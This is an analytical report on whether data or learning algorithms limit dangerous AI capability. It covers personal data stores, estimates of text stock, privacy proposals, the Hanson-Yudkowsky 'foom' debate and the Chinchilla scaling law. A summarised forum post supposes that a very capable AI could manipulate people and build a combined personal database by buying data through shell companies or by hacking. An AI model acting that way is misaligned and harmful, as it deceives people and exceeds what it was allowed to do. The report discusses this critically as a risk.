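# Data or Algorithms: Which Limits Dangerous AI Capability?

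## Data, algorithms and what it means for one to be the limit

Companies and governments keep large numbers of records about identifiable people, including emails, messages, location traces, health files and purchases. One view is that these records would give a future general AI exceptionally rich material, so access to data determines how dangerous AI becomes. The opposing view is that better learning methods matter more, because they produce the same ability from less data.

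### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the weights each time the prediction is off. Developers do this in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples, many of them from the open internet, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

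Some post-training uses demonstrations. People write out good answers, or developers collect a specialist's readings of medical scans, and the model learns to produce similar ones. The rest is mostly reinforcement learning (RL), where nobody has to supply the answer. In its most automatic form, the developer builds an RL environment, which is a task with an automatic score, such as a broken program with a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. The model makes many attempts, and training adjusts its weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The developer therefore needs a problem and a way to check solutions, rather than a record of someone's work.

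All of this is training data, because it changes the weights. A finished model can also read data supplied at use without changing its weights, such as a contract a user pastes in, or material from web search or a database of recent facts that a developer has connected. For personal records, the difference is large. A company that trained a model on ten million customers' emails might get a model that writes better emails but has at most a patchy memory of any one customer. If the company instead gives a finished model a single customer's inbox, the model can write to that customer about their operation last month.

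A model can learn, in a sense, from what it reads while in use. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), judges that models already pick up tasks this way from far fewer examples than training from scratch would take, though the method still has large weaknesses.

### Data, algorithms and compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. By the end of 2025, the largest training runs had probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

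"Algorithms" is a looser word. In the narrow sense, it covers the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights after an error) and the training procedure. This sense excludes data curation, which means selecting, filtering, rewriting or generating training data. Data filtering, one form of curation, removes chosen material, such as hazardous biology, before training. Researchers disagree about whether curation counts as data or algorithms, since it is a method that works on data.

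Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, also falls between data and algorithms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. That is very little data compared with pretraining, but the examples came from a stronger model already trained on a great deal of data. The result therefore shows how little data it can take to copy an existing capability, not to create it in the first place.

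Compute efficiency and sample efficiency are also different measures. A compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. If a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to match performance that used to take 10²⁵, the gain is ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this measure for software progress in general, whether it comes from better algorithms or better data. Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. Either can rise without the other. For example, a network that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each word does less arithmetic per word but may need just as many words of training data. So a fall in the compute needed does not by itself show that data matters less than it did.

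### Three ways to be short of data

Davidson sorts data shortages into three types and credits the scheme to Herbie Bradley.

- **Quantity** is a shortage of more of the same. A developer has Wikipedia articles and could use another million like them.
- **Quality** is a shortage of better examples of a skill that the data already show. A developer has plenty of student attempts at hard mathematics problems and lacks step-by-step solutions by experts.
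- **Coverage** is a shortage of anything at all on some skill or subject. Davidson's example is a developer whose data contain finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one.

A developer can ease a shortage of quality by filtering out the worst examples, which raises the average, but filtering doesn't add coverage. The case for personal data stores is strongest if they fill gaps in coverage, because the open internet already has a lot of ordinary prose but much less about what people do in private.

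### When an input binds

Economists use a production function to relate the quantities of inputs to the quantity of output. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) write one for AI as Y = f(K, L, D, A), where output Y depends on capital K (including computing hardware), labour L, data D, and technology A, in the sense of algorithmic efficiency. They argue that data should be a separate input because it behaves differently from the others. For instance, many firms can use the same dataset at once, and using it does not deplete it. They leave the form of f unspecified. This report's question needs only a shorter version, P = f(C, D, A), where P is performance at some dangerous task and the inputs are compute, data and algorithms.

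The idea of a binding constraint comes from research on poor countries. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked why reforms that worked very well in some places did little or caused harm in others. They assign each obstacle a multiplier, which is the direct gain from easing that obstacle slightly. The most binding constraint is the one with the largest multiplier, and an obstacle that does not bind has a multiplier of zero. Even a conspicuous obstacle can have a tiny multiplier. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing by ending the tax if its main problem is that nobody wants to invest.

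In AI, the binding constraint is the input whose increase would raise P most while the others stay fixed. Data is measured in words or records and algorithms have no natural unit, so comparing them requires a common scale, such as an equal percentage increase in each input or an equal sum of money spent on each. The binding constraint can differ depending on which of these scales is used.

We also can't judge an input by looking at it alone, as Santos and Hani argue about schooling in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*. Average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, but on average this did not raise income per head. Thailand had only as much schooling in 2005 as Ghana had in 2000, yet Thai incomes had boomed while Ghana's stagnated. Some of the extra schooling was of poor quality and taught very little. In other places, people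 may have had the skills, but something else needed for growth was missing.

### Substitutes and fixed proportions

How much a shortage of one input limits output depends on how easily another input can replace it. At one extreme, the inputs must be used in fixed proportions. Ten bicycle frames and eight wheels make only four bicycles, and adding more frames doesn't change that. At the other extreme, one input can freely replace the other, as gas can replace oil in a power station that burns either.

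The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a case falls between these extremes. It is zero for the bicycle and grows as replacement gets easier. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses two values for technology and human skill, 5 for strong substitutes and ½ for strong complements. The same values can be applied to algorithms (A) and data (D) using the standard formula for performance with equal weights, P = (½A^ρ + ½D^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If both inputs start at 1 and algorithms improve a hundredfold while data stays the same, performance rises about 43-fold with σ = 5. With σ = ½, it not quite doubles, and no improvement in algorithms alone could make it double. With σ = 0, where the inputs are needed in fixed proportion, performance does not change.

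Nobody knows the right value for AI. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas see signs of both patterns. The leading models need huge amounts of both data and compute, yet firms can use compute to generate synthetic data. Synthetic data can replace real data up to a point, but it works badly for rare cases and unfamiliar fields.

The elasticity of substitution is hard to estimate. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated it for a related pair of inputs, research compute and researchers' labour. When compute was measured as a raw quantity, the elasticity was 2.58, so the two looked like good substitutes. When it was measured by the number of frontier-scale experiments it could support, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, suggesting that neither input can replace the other. The data covered only four firms over a few years, so the result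 depended mostly on the choice of formula.

### A toy case

A simpler formula shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose performance depends on useful data E = s × D, where D is the number of relevant examples a developer holds and s is the sample efficiency of its learning method. A developer with a million relevant examples and s = 1 has a million units of useful data. If a new learning method raises s to 100, the developer has a hundred million units, the same as if it had kept the old method and collected a hundred times as many examples. A second developer with no relevant examples would still have no useful data after adopting the new method, because 100 × 0 = 0.

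As long as D and s are both above zero, a tenfold rise in either has the same effect, so in percentage terms neither limits capability more than the other. What matters then is which one a particular developer can raise, and how much that costs. Two people could therefore accept the formula and still disagree about whether to worry about databases or research papers.

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) uses the same formula as the toy case, with different letters. It models better use of data as a change from f(d) to f(a·d), with a greater than 1. It also assumes that each extra example eventually improves performance less than the one before, so a hundredfold rise in useful data may raise performance by far less than a hundredfold. Better-placed sensors and more informative examples also raise a, so the formula cannot separate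 a gain in data quality from a gain in method.

They offer another form, f(d + c), for cases where the help comes from outside the task. Here c is the value of material on other subjects, or of a simulation, for the task. When d is zero, f(c) remains, which may be enough to be dangerous. It therefore matters a lot which form fits a given danger. If the ability is a skill, such as finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program, practice on other programs plausibly carries over. But if it depends on a particular fact, such as the address where a named person slept last Tuesday, general knowledge of people helps little unless some record bears on that fact.

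### For which danger, for whom and when

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm. Five matter here: biology, cyber attack, persuasion, surveillance and automated AI research. They draw on different data. Help with making a pathogen would draw on technical literature and laboratory instructions, and hardly at all on personal records. For cyber attack, code is abundant and a program can often check whether an attack worked, which makes the task well suited to RL environments. Persuasion might draw on personal records about the audience when the model is in use. For surveillance, personal records are almost the capability itself. For automated AI research, Davidson finds plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates good research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

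Whether data or algorithms are the limit also depends on the actor. Tucker and colleagues distinguish two effects of better sample efficiency. The access effect lets people with little data reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets everyone get more out of the data they have. Fake video illustrates the access effect. A system that needed thousands of hours of footage of its target would threaten few people, but by 2020 a system could work from 32 frames. The performance effect favours whoever already has the data, at least where extra performance is worth more to them. A government with a nation's phone logs gains from every rise in s, while in the toy case a criminal group with no logs gains nothing until it buys or steals some. Defenders improve too, so wider access to an ability does not lead directly to more harm.

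The input that limits AI capability can change over time, because easing one constraint may leave another as the limit. Evidence about what limited the models of 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to what limits those of 2026. Davidson thinks progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality internet text, but that new techniques such as RL kept the overall pace up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that from January 2025 improvements came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements had come largely from bigger pretraining runs.

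### What each kind of evidence can show

The ideal evidence would be a table showing what data each AI company trains on, how well its models perform and how much they earn. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that no such table is public, so the case has to rest on less direct evidence.

Theory can establish what is possible under stated assumptions, for example that a certain type of learner needs at least a certain number of examples to reach a given accuracy. It does not show how close today's systems are to that bound. Measurements of past progress cover real systems, but the inputs all grew together, so it is hard to attribute a gain in ability to any one of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year and datasets 2.5-fold, while algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold. Epoch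 AI adds that such records cannot show what would have happened if a developer had scaled up an old model tenfold with the methods of its day.

Researchers can test whether an input is a binding constraint by changing it and holding the others fixed. The usual weakness of these experiments is their small scale, because few researchers can afford to train large models twice. Epoch AI describes one set of training experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP but whose conclusions were extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, 100,000 times as much compute.

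Observing AI systems in use can settle whether existing data and methods were enough to cause a particular harm, because if the harm happened, they were. It gives weaker evidence about whether more data would have made the harm worse. What developers pay for data is also useful evidence, because firms seldom spend heavily on an input they already have in plenty, though prices reflect scarcity and bargaining as well as importance.

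Forecasts are the only way to study systems that do not yet exist, and they rely on guesses. The most important one here is about a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical rapid rise in ability as AI systems improve AI software without more hardware. Davidson expects a lack of data to slow this rise but not stop it, and part of his argument depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has built.

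## The argument from large stores of personal data

Large stores of personal data could make AI more dangerous in two ways. A developer could train a model on the data to make it more capable, or someone could give a trained model particular people's records to help it deceive or steer them. Writers often conflate the two, but training takes trillions of words, while a model may need only one person's inbox to manipulate them.

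### Records as training data

The argument about training has five steps:

1. A model becomes more capable as it trains on more good data.
2. Developers have already used most of the good public text.
3. Private and government records are far larger than public text, or show things that public text leaves out.
4. The holders of these records will train on them or let others do so.
5. The extra capability will include dangerous capabilities.

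If all five hold, control of the records largely decides how dangerous AI becomes.

*Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, supports steps 1 and 3. It argues that every major leap in AI came with a large increase in data. Its examples include ImageNet (a large set of labelled pictures), DeepMind's game-playing programs, and the GPT series of language models. It compares buying a hundred times more chips without finding more data to owning a huge truck with only enough fuel for a small car. The comparison assumes that data and compute are needed in fixed proportions, which nobody has established.

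Some of the examples also fit the argument badly. DeepMind got its data by having programs play video games and Go, and its program AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself. Those advances needed data, but not records about people. The essay also lists the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on the grounds that its main purpose was to process more data, but it could equally be counted as an advance in algorithms. The GPT models are better evidence, since they learned from text that people had written for other reasons.

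The usual argument for step 4 is competition. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, a 2023 post on an AI safety forum, argues that as companies get closer to a race, one of them becomes more likely to train on everything on its servers, including data that was never public. Step 5 gets the least attention because the people who argue hardest for the first three steps mostly want the extra capability.

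### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort stays the same and recalcitrance falls to a tenth, the system improves ten times as fast. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be very low for what he called content, because human civilisation has already produced so much of it. A smart AI might become much better by quickly reading the whole internet.

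A commenter on the summary asks why a system that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. That is roughly what happened. Developers trained language models on a large part of the public web while the models were still much weaker than people at most tasks, so a later system would not make a sudden jump by reading the internet for the first time.

Law, ownership and the fear of leaks keep private records out of training, although today's models could read them. A change in the law, a theft or a reckless developer could make a large amount available for training at once. How much this would increase capability depends on how much the records contain that a model has not already learned elsewhere.

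### What the 180 zettabytes are

IFP's estimate of the unused data is enormous. It puts the data that the world has digitised at about 180 zettabytes. For comparison, it looked at 952 AI models for which Epoch AI lists a reported or estimated training-set size. The largest set was the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at about 180 terabytes. A zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes and a terabyte is 10¹², so the ratio is

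(180 × 10²¹) / (180 × 10¹²) = 10⁹

That ratio is a billion, as in the body of the essay, although the title has a million. Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, but Willison (2026) reported in July that Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, had trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. A token is the unit in which models process data, about three-quarters of a word in English text. At IFP's rate of six bytes per token, Inkling's training set is about 270 terabytes, which lowers the ratio to about 670 million.

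The bigger problem is that IFP treats the 180 zettabytes as a store of data that developers could train on. The number matches a forecast from IDC, a market research firm. In Help Net Security's *How much of the data created and replicated should be stored?*, IDC gives 64.2 zettabytes for 2020 and expects growth of 23% a year, which comes to 181 zettabytes in 2025. But IDC is measuring how much data people and machines create, capture, replicate and consume each year. This yearly flow includes copies, so a film presumably counts again each time someone streams it.

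According to IDC figures in Help Net Security, less than 2% of the new data from 2020 was still stored in 2021. The rest was temporary or had been overwritten by newer data. If the same share of 180 zettabytes were kept, about 3.6 zettabytes would remain from that year, in addition to whatever remained from earlier years.

Much of the flow is also video. In a 2019 forecast, IDC expected connected devices to create 79.4 zettabytes of data in 2025, mostly from video equipment such as surveillance cameras. That is nearly half of the 175 zettabytes that IDC forecast for the whole world in 2025, in a white paper for the disk-drive maker Seagate. A camera pointed at a car park overnight produces many gigabytes of almost identical pictures. The footage could be very useful for tracking a person who walks through the car park, but a model would learn little from the rest of it.

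A file's size in bytes can be a poor measure of how much information it gives a model. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2022) roughly estimates that an image is worth 30 tokens of text to a model, or about 120 bytes of plain text, while a photo file often takes up several million bytes. The 30-token figure is a midpoint between two very different estimates, 3 tokens and several hundred, but even several hundred tokens would be only a few thousand bytes.

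### How much text there is

Counting text in tokens gives a better comparison. There are two independent estimates, one by Villalobos and colleagues and one in Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), a blog post that goes through the world's text source by source.

| Stock, in trillions of tokens | Educating Silicon | Villalobos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
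| Public web pages in search engines, unfiltered | no estimate | 510 |
| Public web text good enough for training | 60–160 | about 50–200 |
| Facebook posts | 140 | 100 |
| Stored instant messages | 650 | over 1,000 |
| Email | 1,200 (five years) | 625 (one year) |

The range of 50 to 200 trillion comes from multiplying Villalobos and colleagues' figure of 510 trillion by the 10–40% of web text they judge usable. The 510 trillion figure could itself be anywhere from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

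The estimates for private text are rougher still. For email, Educating Silicon starts with about 350 billion messages a day and removes spam and messages sent to several people, which leaves 11 billion. At 50 words each and five years of storage, this comes to about 900 trillion words, or 1,200 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues also assume 50 words, but they suppose that a tenth of all emails are unique, which gives over twice as many tokens per year. They also make an error in their figure for instant messages, converting an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, although their own rule of 0.8 words per token gives about 7. These estimates are probably accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is enough for this argument.

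Educating Silicon concludes that all the text anyone could gather, public and private, might reach 2,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate about 3,000 trillion for the web, closed platforms and messaging apps. These totals are between 40 and 100 times the size of training sets of 30 to 45 trillion tokens, far below the ratio of a billion obtained by counting bytes instead of text.

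Developers would quickly use up even a hundredfold increase. Training sets have recently grown about 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate, tripling the available text would add about fifteen months of supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that if current trends continue, developers will use up the whole stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. They expect that adding text from closed platforms and messaging apps would delay this by only about a year and a half.

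Reaching these totals would also require one developer to obtain all the data, which Villalobos and colleagues doubt is possible because rival companies hold different parts. This division matters less for the largest holders. Educating Silicon estimates that Gmail alone contains around 400 trillion tokens, about nine times the size of Inkling's training set. Intelligence agencies may hold other large stores. From 2011, a US National Security Agency program kept 30 days of phone calls for whole countries, including the Bahamas. An agency that kept a tenth of the world's calls for a year would have about 70 trillion words, though there is no evidence that any agency does this.

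### What the extra text would teach

More text helps only if it contains something new, and most raw web text doesn't. Villalobos and colleagues describe an experiment by Marion and others in which researchers removed duplicates from a web crawl and then dropped half of the remaining text. A model performed best when trained on what was left, about 10% of the original crawl. Adding the other 90% back gave no apparent benefit.

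Some repetition helps. FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens, would shrink to 3 or 4 trillion without duplicates. Its makers tried removing every duplicate, and the resulting models performed worse, according to Educating Silicon. One possible reason is that people copy good pages more often than bad ones, so the duplicates give extra weight to better text. But a model can't learn something from repetition if none of the copies contain it.

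By this standard, private messages look like a poor source. WhatsApp messages average under six words and often make sense only to someone who knows what the two people were talking about. Email is better, but at least half of it is spam, and much of the rest is newsletters and receipts that millions of people receive in nearly the same form. The public web contains plenty of informal conversation, so it is far from clear that training on all of Gmail would make a model better at designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network.

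The strongest case for private data rests on the gap in coverage that Davidson described, where the data show finished work but not how anyone did it. A company's records often contain the missing steps, such as the first draft, the manager's objections, the failed version and the fix.

IFP makes a related point about health records, financial transactions, sensor readings and supply chains. Organisations keep checking these records for accuracy because they use them to make decisions, and IFP concludes that even a small fraction of the records would be extraordinarily valuable for specialised AI. This is plausible, but IFP doesn't test it by training a model with and without such records. Accurate records also may not show how a task is done. For example, a bank's transaction log can be accurate and contain nothing about why anyone approved a loan.

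Code is the only kind of work record with a published estimate of its volume. Educating Silicon puts all the code ever written at about 20 trillion tokens, of which less than 1 trillion is public. The rest is private, though much of it may no longer exist. This private code could matter for cyber attacks and automated AI research. But developers need fewer human examples in programming, because code can be checked automatically. Villalobos and colleagues note that training on model-generated data has shown much promise in programming, mathematics and games.

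Work records also leave out most of what happens at work. People speak about 115 trillion words a day, and Educating Silicon estimates that about 1% of this volume is recorded, mostly as email and messages. If a senior engineer tells a junior one in the corridor why a design will fail, the company's servers will contain the new design but perhaps not the explanation.

### Records that a finished AI reads

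The second argument involves far less data. Someone who sends two 50-word emails a day writes about 180,000 words in five years. That is far too little to train a large model, but it would fit in the context window of several current models.

*Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* argues that manipulating someone requires a good simulation of them, meaning a way to predict how they will react. Humans have only crude simulations of one another, yet they have persuaded each other to kill, and even to kill themselves in large numbers. More data about a person improves the simulation. Once the data has left that person's device, it is very hard to delete, because companies keep copies for legal reasons or lose track of them. Names, phone numbers, email addresses and browser fingerprints let someone match records across databases. The post expresses hope that no such combined database exists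 today, but argues that a very capable AI could build one by buying data through shell companies or by hacking.

The post concludes that limiting the flow of identifiable data would make it harder for an AI to deceive people or change their preferences, and might buy time. It concedes that privacy would not help much against an AI that set out to destroy humanity by force. It also sets aside government surveillance, on the ground that this doesn't threaten human existence. That exclusion is questionable, because a government can search records for its opponents without simulating anyone's mind.

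### What the critics got right

Commenters on the post raised several good objections. The post originally cited Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on Facebook users, as an example of successful mass manipulation. One commenter replied that the firm's data was far too crude to have any effect and that Donald Trump's campaign had not even used it. The post's author accepted the correction and removed the example. Another commenter added that the firm had a commercial interest in exaggerating its power, and that nobody had needed an accurate model of the author to plant the false belief that the firm's manipulation had worked.

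The post's other main example was a Facebook experiment showing that a social network could influence its users' psychology. A commenter pointed out that the effect was small.

A commenter who had worked for several years on machine learning for targeted advertising raised another objection. In their experience, most people fall into groups, and an advertiser can match a person to a group and use whatever works on that group. If so, hiding your own data does little good unless everyone similar to you hides theirs. The author largely agreed and saw no realistic way to stop models from getting better at predicting people in general, but still hoped to protect small groups whose judgement matters a lot, such as AI safety researchers.

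Another commenter argued that extra data about a person has diminishing returns. If a simulation's accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, then going from 10 messages to 100 improves it as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. On this view, a thirty-year-old who has always used unencrypted services has already revealed more than 90% of what matters. The same commenter thought that public posts might reveal enough on their own, and that they are worse than private messages in one respect, because they end up in the training data of many AI systems while private messages reach only a few.

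The objection about diminishing returns applies better to personality and style than to particular facts. Someone's ten-thousandth message about lunch adds almost nothing to a simulation of them, but one message about a secret debt could be enough to blackmail them, and no number of public posts would reveal that debt. A fraudster impersonating a finance director also has a much better chance if they know which invoice the company is waiting for than if they only know how the director writes. The logarithmic curve describes how well a model predicts a typical reaction, but these dangers depend on particular facts.

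Personal data can also go out of date. One commenter observed that knowing what a person thought a year ago doesn't tell you what they think now. Cutting off the flow of new data therefore has some value even after years of exposure, because existing databases don't include later changes, such as a debt that someone takes on next year.

None of this shows how much personal data adds to a model's persuasiveness. Experiments can measure that directly by giving a model information about some of the people it tries to persuade but not others.

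### What companies do with the records they hold

Google, Microsoft and Meta already hold much of the private text, so a lot depends on how they allow themselves to use it. In July 2023 Google's privacy policy stated that the company used "publicly available information to help train Google's AI models". In *Google Is Using Its Vast Data Stores to Train AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) took this change to cover the surveillance data that Google had collected over the years. The sentence he quoted refers only to publicly available information, which, as one reader commented, does not sound like a description of Google's own data. Another reader noted that Gmail had its own policy.

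According to Educating Silicon, Meta used no user data to train Llama 3, its 2024 model. Mark Zuckerberg had nevertheless boasted that the company's user data was larger than Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in many training sets. These examples show that two of the largest holders of personal data did not openly claim the right to train on private messages in 2023 and 2024. They are poor evidence of what any developer does in 2026, because companies can change their policies at short notice. Schneier noticed that Google's wording had changed within ten days.

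A company that promises not to read data can still read it. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* points out that in 2023 Google held the decryption keys to everything its users stored, except for business customers who had chosen to manage their own. The post expects internal rules and Google's own staff to get in the way of using all this data. Educating Silicon considers private data clearly off limits to responsible companies. It argues that the consequences of a mistake would be too serious even with training methods designed to protect privacy, but adds that intelligence agencies and "nefarious actors" might not be so careful.

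### Proposals to open the stores

IFP thinks that private data stays locked up because owners lose control of it once they share it. Anyone who buys a dataset can copy it and compete with the owner for future sales. IFP proposes attribution-based control, which requires that data owners can decide which of an AI system's predictions their data supports, and that users can decide which sources contribute to their answers. A hospital could then earn money each time its records helped with an answer, much as a musician earns royalties, and could withdraw the records from uses it disliked.

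A developer could build this by dividing a model into parts that are each trained on one owner's data, or by keeping the records in separate databases that the model searches when it answers. Records in these databases are supplied at use and are not training data. To protect privacy, IFP proposes secure areas on chips where nobody can see the data, and methods for computing on encrypted data. It describes the overhead as comparable to that of encrypting ordinary web traffic. This is hard to believe for computation on fully encrypted data, which has typically been thousands of times slower than ordinary computation.

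IFP wants the US government to pay for the early work, as it did for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The defence research agency DARPA would build a first system, the National Science Foundation would subsidise early users, and the standards agency NIST would write the technical standards.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another US think tank, would start with data that the government already holds. FAI's *The Data Crunch* (2026) argues that the leading developers have consumed much of the easily accessible data, and that copyright lawsuits have made even openly available material risky to use. It proposes a US Data Accelerator, in which the government and private partners would prepare federal data for training AI. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for resources to make federal datasets available "in AI-ready formats", according to USAFacts, which publishes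 government statistics. Hwang and Levine, two FAI researchers, suggest in *Securing Access to Foreign Data Flows for AI* that US trade deals could include exceptions to other countries' privacy and intellectual property rules.

Much government data is not about private individuals, and some collections are smaller than one might expect. Educating Silicon estimates that US federal court documents contain 2.7 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of Behemoth's training set. The documents are already public, but at ten cents a page, a full copy would cost about $1 billion. Making such records free would give models more examples of legal work but add little to the total amount of text.

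### Proposals to close them

People who worry about manipulation want companies to have less access to personal data. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* recommends end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message, with users keeping their own keys. It also favours storing data across many computers instead of on one company's servers, and letting people run models on their own machines so that their questions never reach a developer. These measures are meant to make it impossible for the company to misuse the data, so that nobody has to trust its policy.

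The two camps disagree about whether technical privacy protections solve the problem. IFP relies partly on differential privacy, which adds noise so that nobody can recover an individual's record from a model, and on federated learning, which trains a model across many sites without gathering the data in one place. The 2023 post expresses doubt that either would help with manipulation, because both methods hide individual records while letting a model learn from them in aggregate. If most people fall into groups, as the advertising engineer believed, a model could learn how to manipulate each group without revealing any one person's data. The methods would help much more against blackmail or impersonation, where the attacker needs the record itself.

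Closing the stores is difficult. Encryption protects new messages, but not old ones that a company has already copied. It also makes services less convenient, which the post's author admitted most people would not put up with. The author suggested making companies responsible instead of individual users, just as carmakers, not drivers, are responsible for an engine that might explode. In a March 2026 report on publicly available data, ITIF, a US technology policy think tank, recommended that policymakers regulate what AI systems produce and leave their training data mostly alone. That could work against a model that reveals someone's address to a stranger, but it would be harder to apply to a model that has learned which arguments work on lonely people, because each message it writes might look harmless.

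## Theory: how far better learning can replace data

A developer that can't get private records can instead learn more from the text it already has. People have argued about how far this could go since long before language models, and a 2008 debate set out the two positions that most later writers take.

### Content or architecture

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a shared blog about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, a jump they called "foom". They debated it again in person in 2011. Much of their disagreement was about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson thought it was mostly content, the enormous stock of particular facts, skills and methods that a civilisation builds up. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, by which he meant the general design of a thinking process.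 Architecture in this sense is broader than the layout of a neural network, and closer to what most people now mean by algorithms.

One of Hanson's first examples in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team didn't pull far ahead of everyone else, as it should have if a few deep insights were enough. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that a useful tool also needs "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

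In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson applied this to AI, arguing that most of the field's successes had come when cheaper hardware let researchers run old methods with more computing power. He also drew on the experience of Douglas Lenat, who had built Eurisko, an early program that tried to improve its own methods. Lenat concluded that such programs were held back mainly by their lack of knowledge, since a system with more knowledge can learn faster. He then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Hanson admitted that Cyc still did not learn fast, but he expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources".

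Yudkowsky's best-known argument was that humans completely dominate chimpanzees despite being close relatives, and no amount of teaching turns a chimpanzee into a scientist. He took this as a sign that a change in brain design can matter more than any amount of knowledge. Hanson replied that the human advantage was culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, and once they passed on enough of it, knowledge accumulated over generations. In the 2011 debate he added that people with better brains, left in a forest without our accumulated knowledge, would still be outcompeted by the rest of us. The chimpanzee case can't settle the matter because humans differ from chimpanzees in both brain and culture, and nobody can observe how history would have gone with only one of those differences.

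### How later readers scored it

A reader who reviewed the debate's predictions in 2023 judged Hanson's slightly more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc as almost worthless, since modern systems use none of its millions of hand-entered facts. But he also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and the next fifteen years of progress depended on enormous increases in compute. He also doubted that AI projects would share much with one another, and in 2011 compared them to species that exchange genes only among themselves. Most of the field now uses the same architecture, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, images and speech.

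Readers disagreed most about human knowledge, because language models provide evidence for both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions. A language model's training data include a large part of what people have written, which is exactly what Hanson meant by content. Its architecture is simple and fairly uniform, and the same network can write code, translate and answer legal questions. Yudkowsky later said that models like GPT-3 were simpler and more general than even he had expected. The reader who scored the debate looked for a clear prediction of this in the text and found none.

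One commenter asked whether modern chips or the papers describing the transformer would have helped AI researchers more in 2008, and thought the papers would have. Hanson's supporters could answer that nobody would have discovered how well the transformer works without the chips to train large ones. The question treats chips and algorithms as separate inputs, but in practice researchers needed each to see the value of the other.

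Cyc also illustrates that data only helps a system that can learn from it. It was a huge collection of human knowledge, but it was of little use because no learning method could do much with it.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

The debate had no numbers for how much one input can replace another. Scaling laws supply some. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built using it:

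L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token on average. Lower is better.
- E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The team estimated it at 1.69.
- N is the number of parameters, or weights, in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
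- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. A is about 406, B about 411, α about 0.34 and β about 0.28.

A/N^α is therefore the loss from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the loss from having too little data. Because the formula adds these terms, a bigger model can't shrink the data term and can only offset a large one by shrinking the size term.

This puts a limit on how much data a bigger model can save. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, since every token passes through every parameter. On a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% bigger has to use about 1% less text. The bigger model lowers the size term by about α percent, and the missing text raises the data term by about β percent. The model is compute-optimal, meaning that it has the lowest loss possible for its budget, when these two changes cancel out:

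α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

It follows that the size term is β/α times the data term, so the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term.

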